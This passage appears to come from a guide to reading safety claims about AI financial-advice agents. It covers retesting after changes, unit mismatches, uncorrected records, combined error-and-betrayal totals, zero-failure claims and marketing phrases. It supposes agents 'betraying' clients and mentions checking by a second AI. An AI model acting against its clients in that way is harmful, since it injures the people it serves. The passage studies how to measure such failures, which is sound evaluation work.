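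Other changes can matter as much as a new model. AIUC lists changes to the agent's instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and spending authority, as well as expansion to new groups of customers. It suggests retesting only the affected parts if the operator can show that the rest has not changed.

Reviewers can give the old and new versions of an agent the same past decisions. If the versions agree on 98%, reviewers can concentrate on the other 2%, because the evidence about the old version still applies where the decisions are identical. This works well for single recommendations but is less reliable for an agent that makes a series of trades, since one different trade changes the account it has to work with the next day.

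### Mistakes in published claims

Comparing rates in different units can make a dangerous agent look safe. A company might report that its agent fails in 0.1% of decisions, while 0.6% of human advisers commit misconduct each year. If the agent makes 20 decisions a year for each client, it harms about 2% of its clients annually, or 2,000 per 100,000. Human advisers harm 18 per 100,000. The agent is therefore about 110 times as likely as a human adviser to harm a client, even though the company's figures make it look six times as safe.

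Claims based on uncorrected records usually cite complaints, for example that an AI agent receives fewer than human advisers do. Using uncorrected human records can also make an AI agent look worse by comparison if reviewers check all its accounts. An agent with 10 failures per 100,000 client-years is above the uncorrected human rate of 6 but below the corrected rate of 18. Readers should ask how each side's failures were found.

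Companies that report only one total for error and betrayal often claim something like "almost 40% fewer failures than human advisers". That claim would be true of an agent with 1 error and 10 betrayals per 100,000 client-years, even though its betrayal rate is two-thirds above the limit.

Claims of zero failures need especially careful reading. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while a report on Google's Gemini varied the number of attempts from 5 to 30. None of these counts is a number of independent trials. The paper selected one early document per developer, so it doesn't show how common the practice is, but its warning about reporting "0%" alone applies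 to any product. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, a reader can't rule out that 0% was rounded down from 0.4%, which is 22 times the limit of 18 per 100,000.

Some other phrases should also prompt a question:

- **"We refund 90% of losses."** This may cover only the losses that clients report. If they discover a third of them, the operator refunds 30%.
- **"Tested on 10,000 cases."** These may be 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each.
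- **"Independently checked by another AI."** The claim needs a figure for how many known failures the second model caught.
- **"Proven over three years."** The current version may be three weeks old.
- **"Lower average losses than human advisers."** The average may come from calm years, and it gives no idea of how many clients one bad update could reach.
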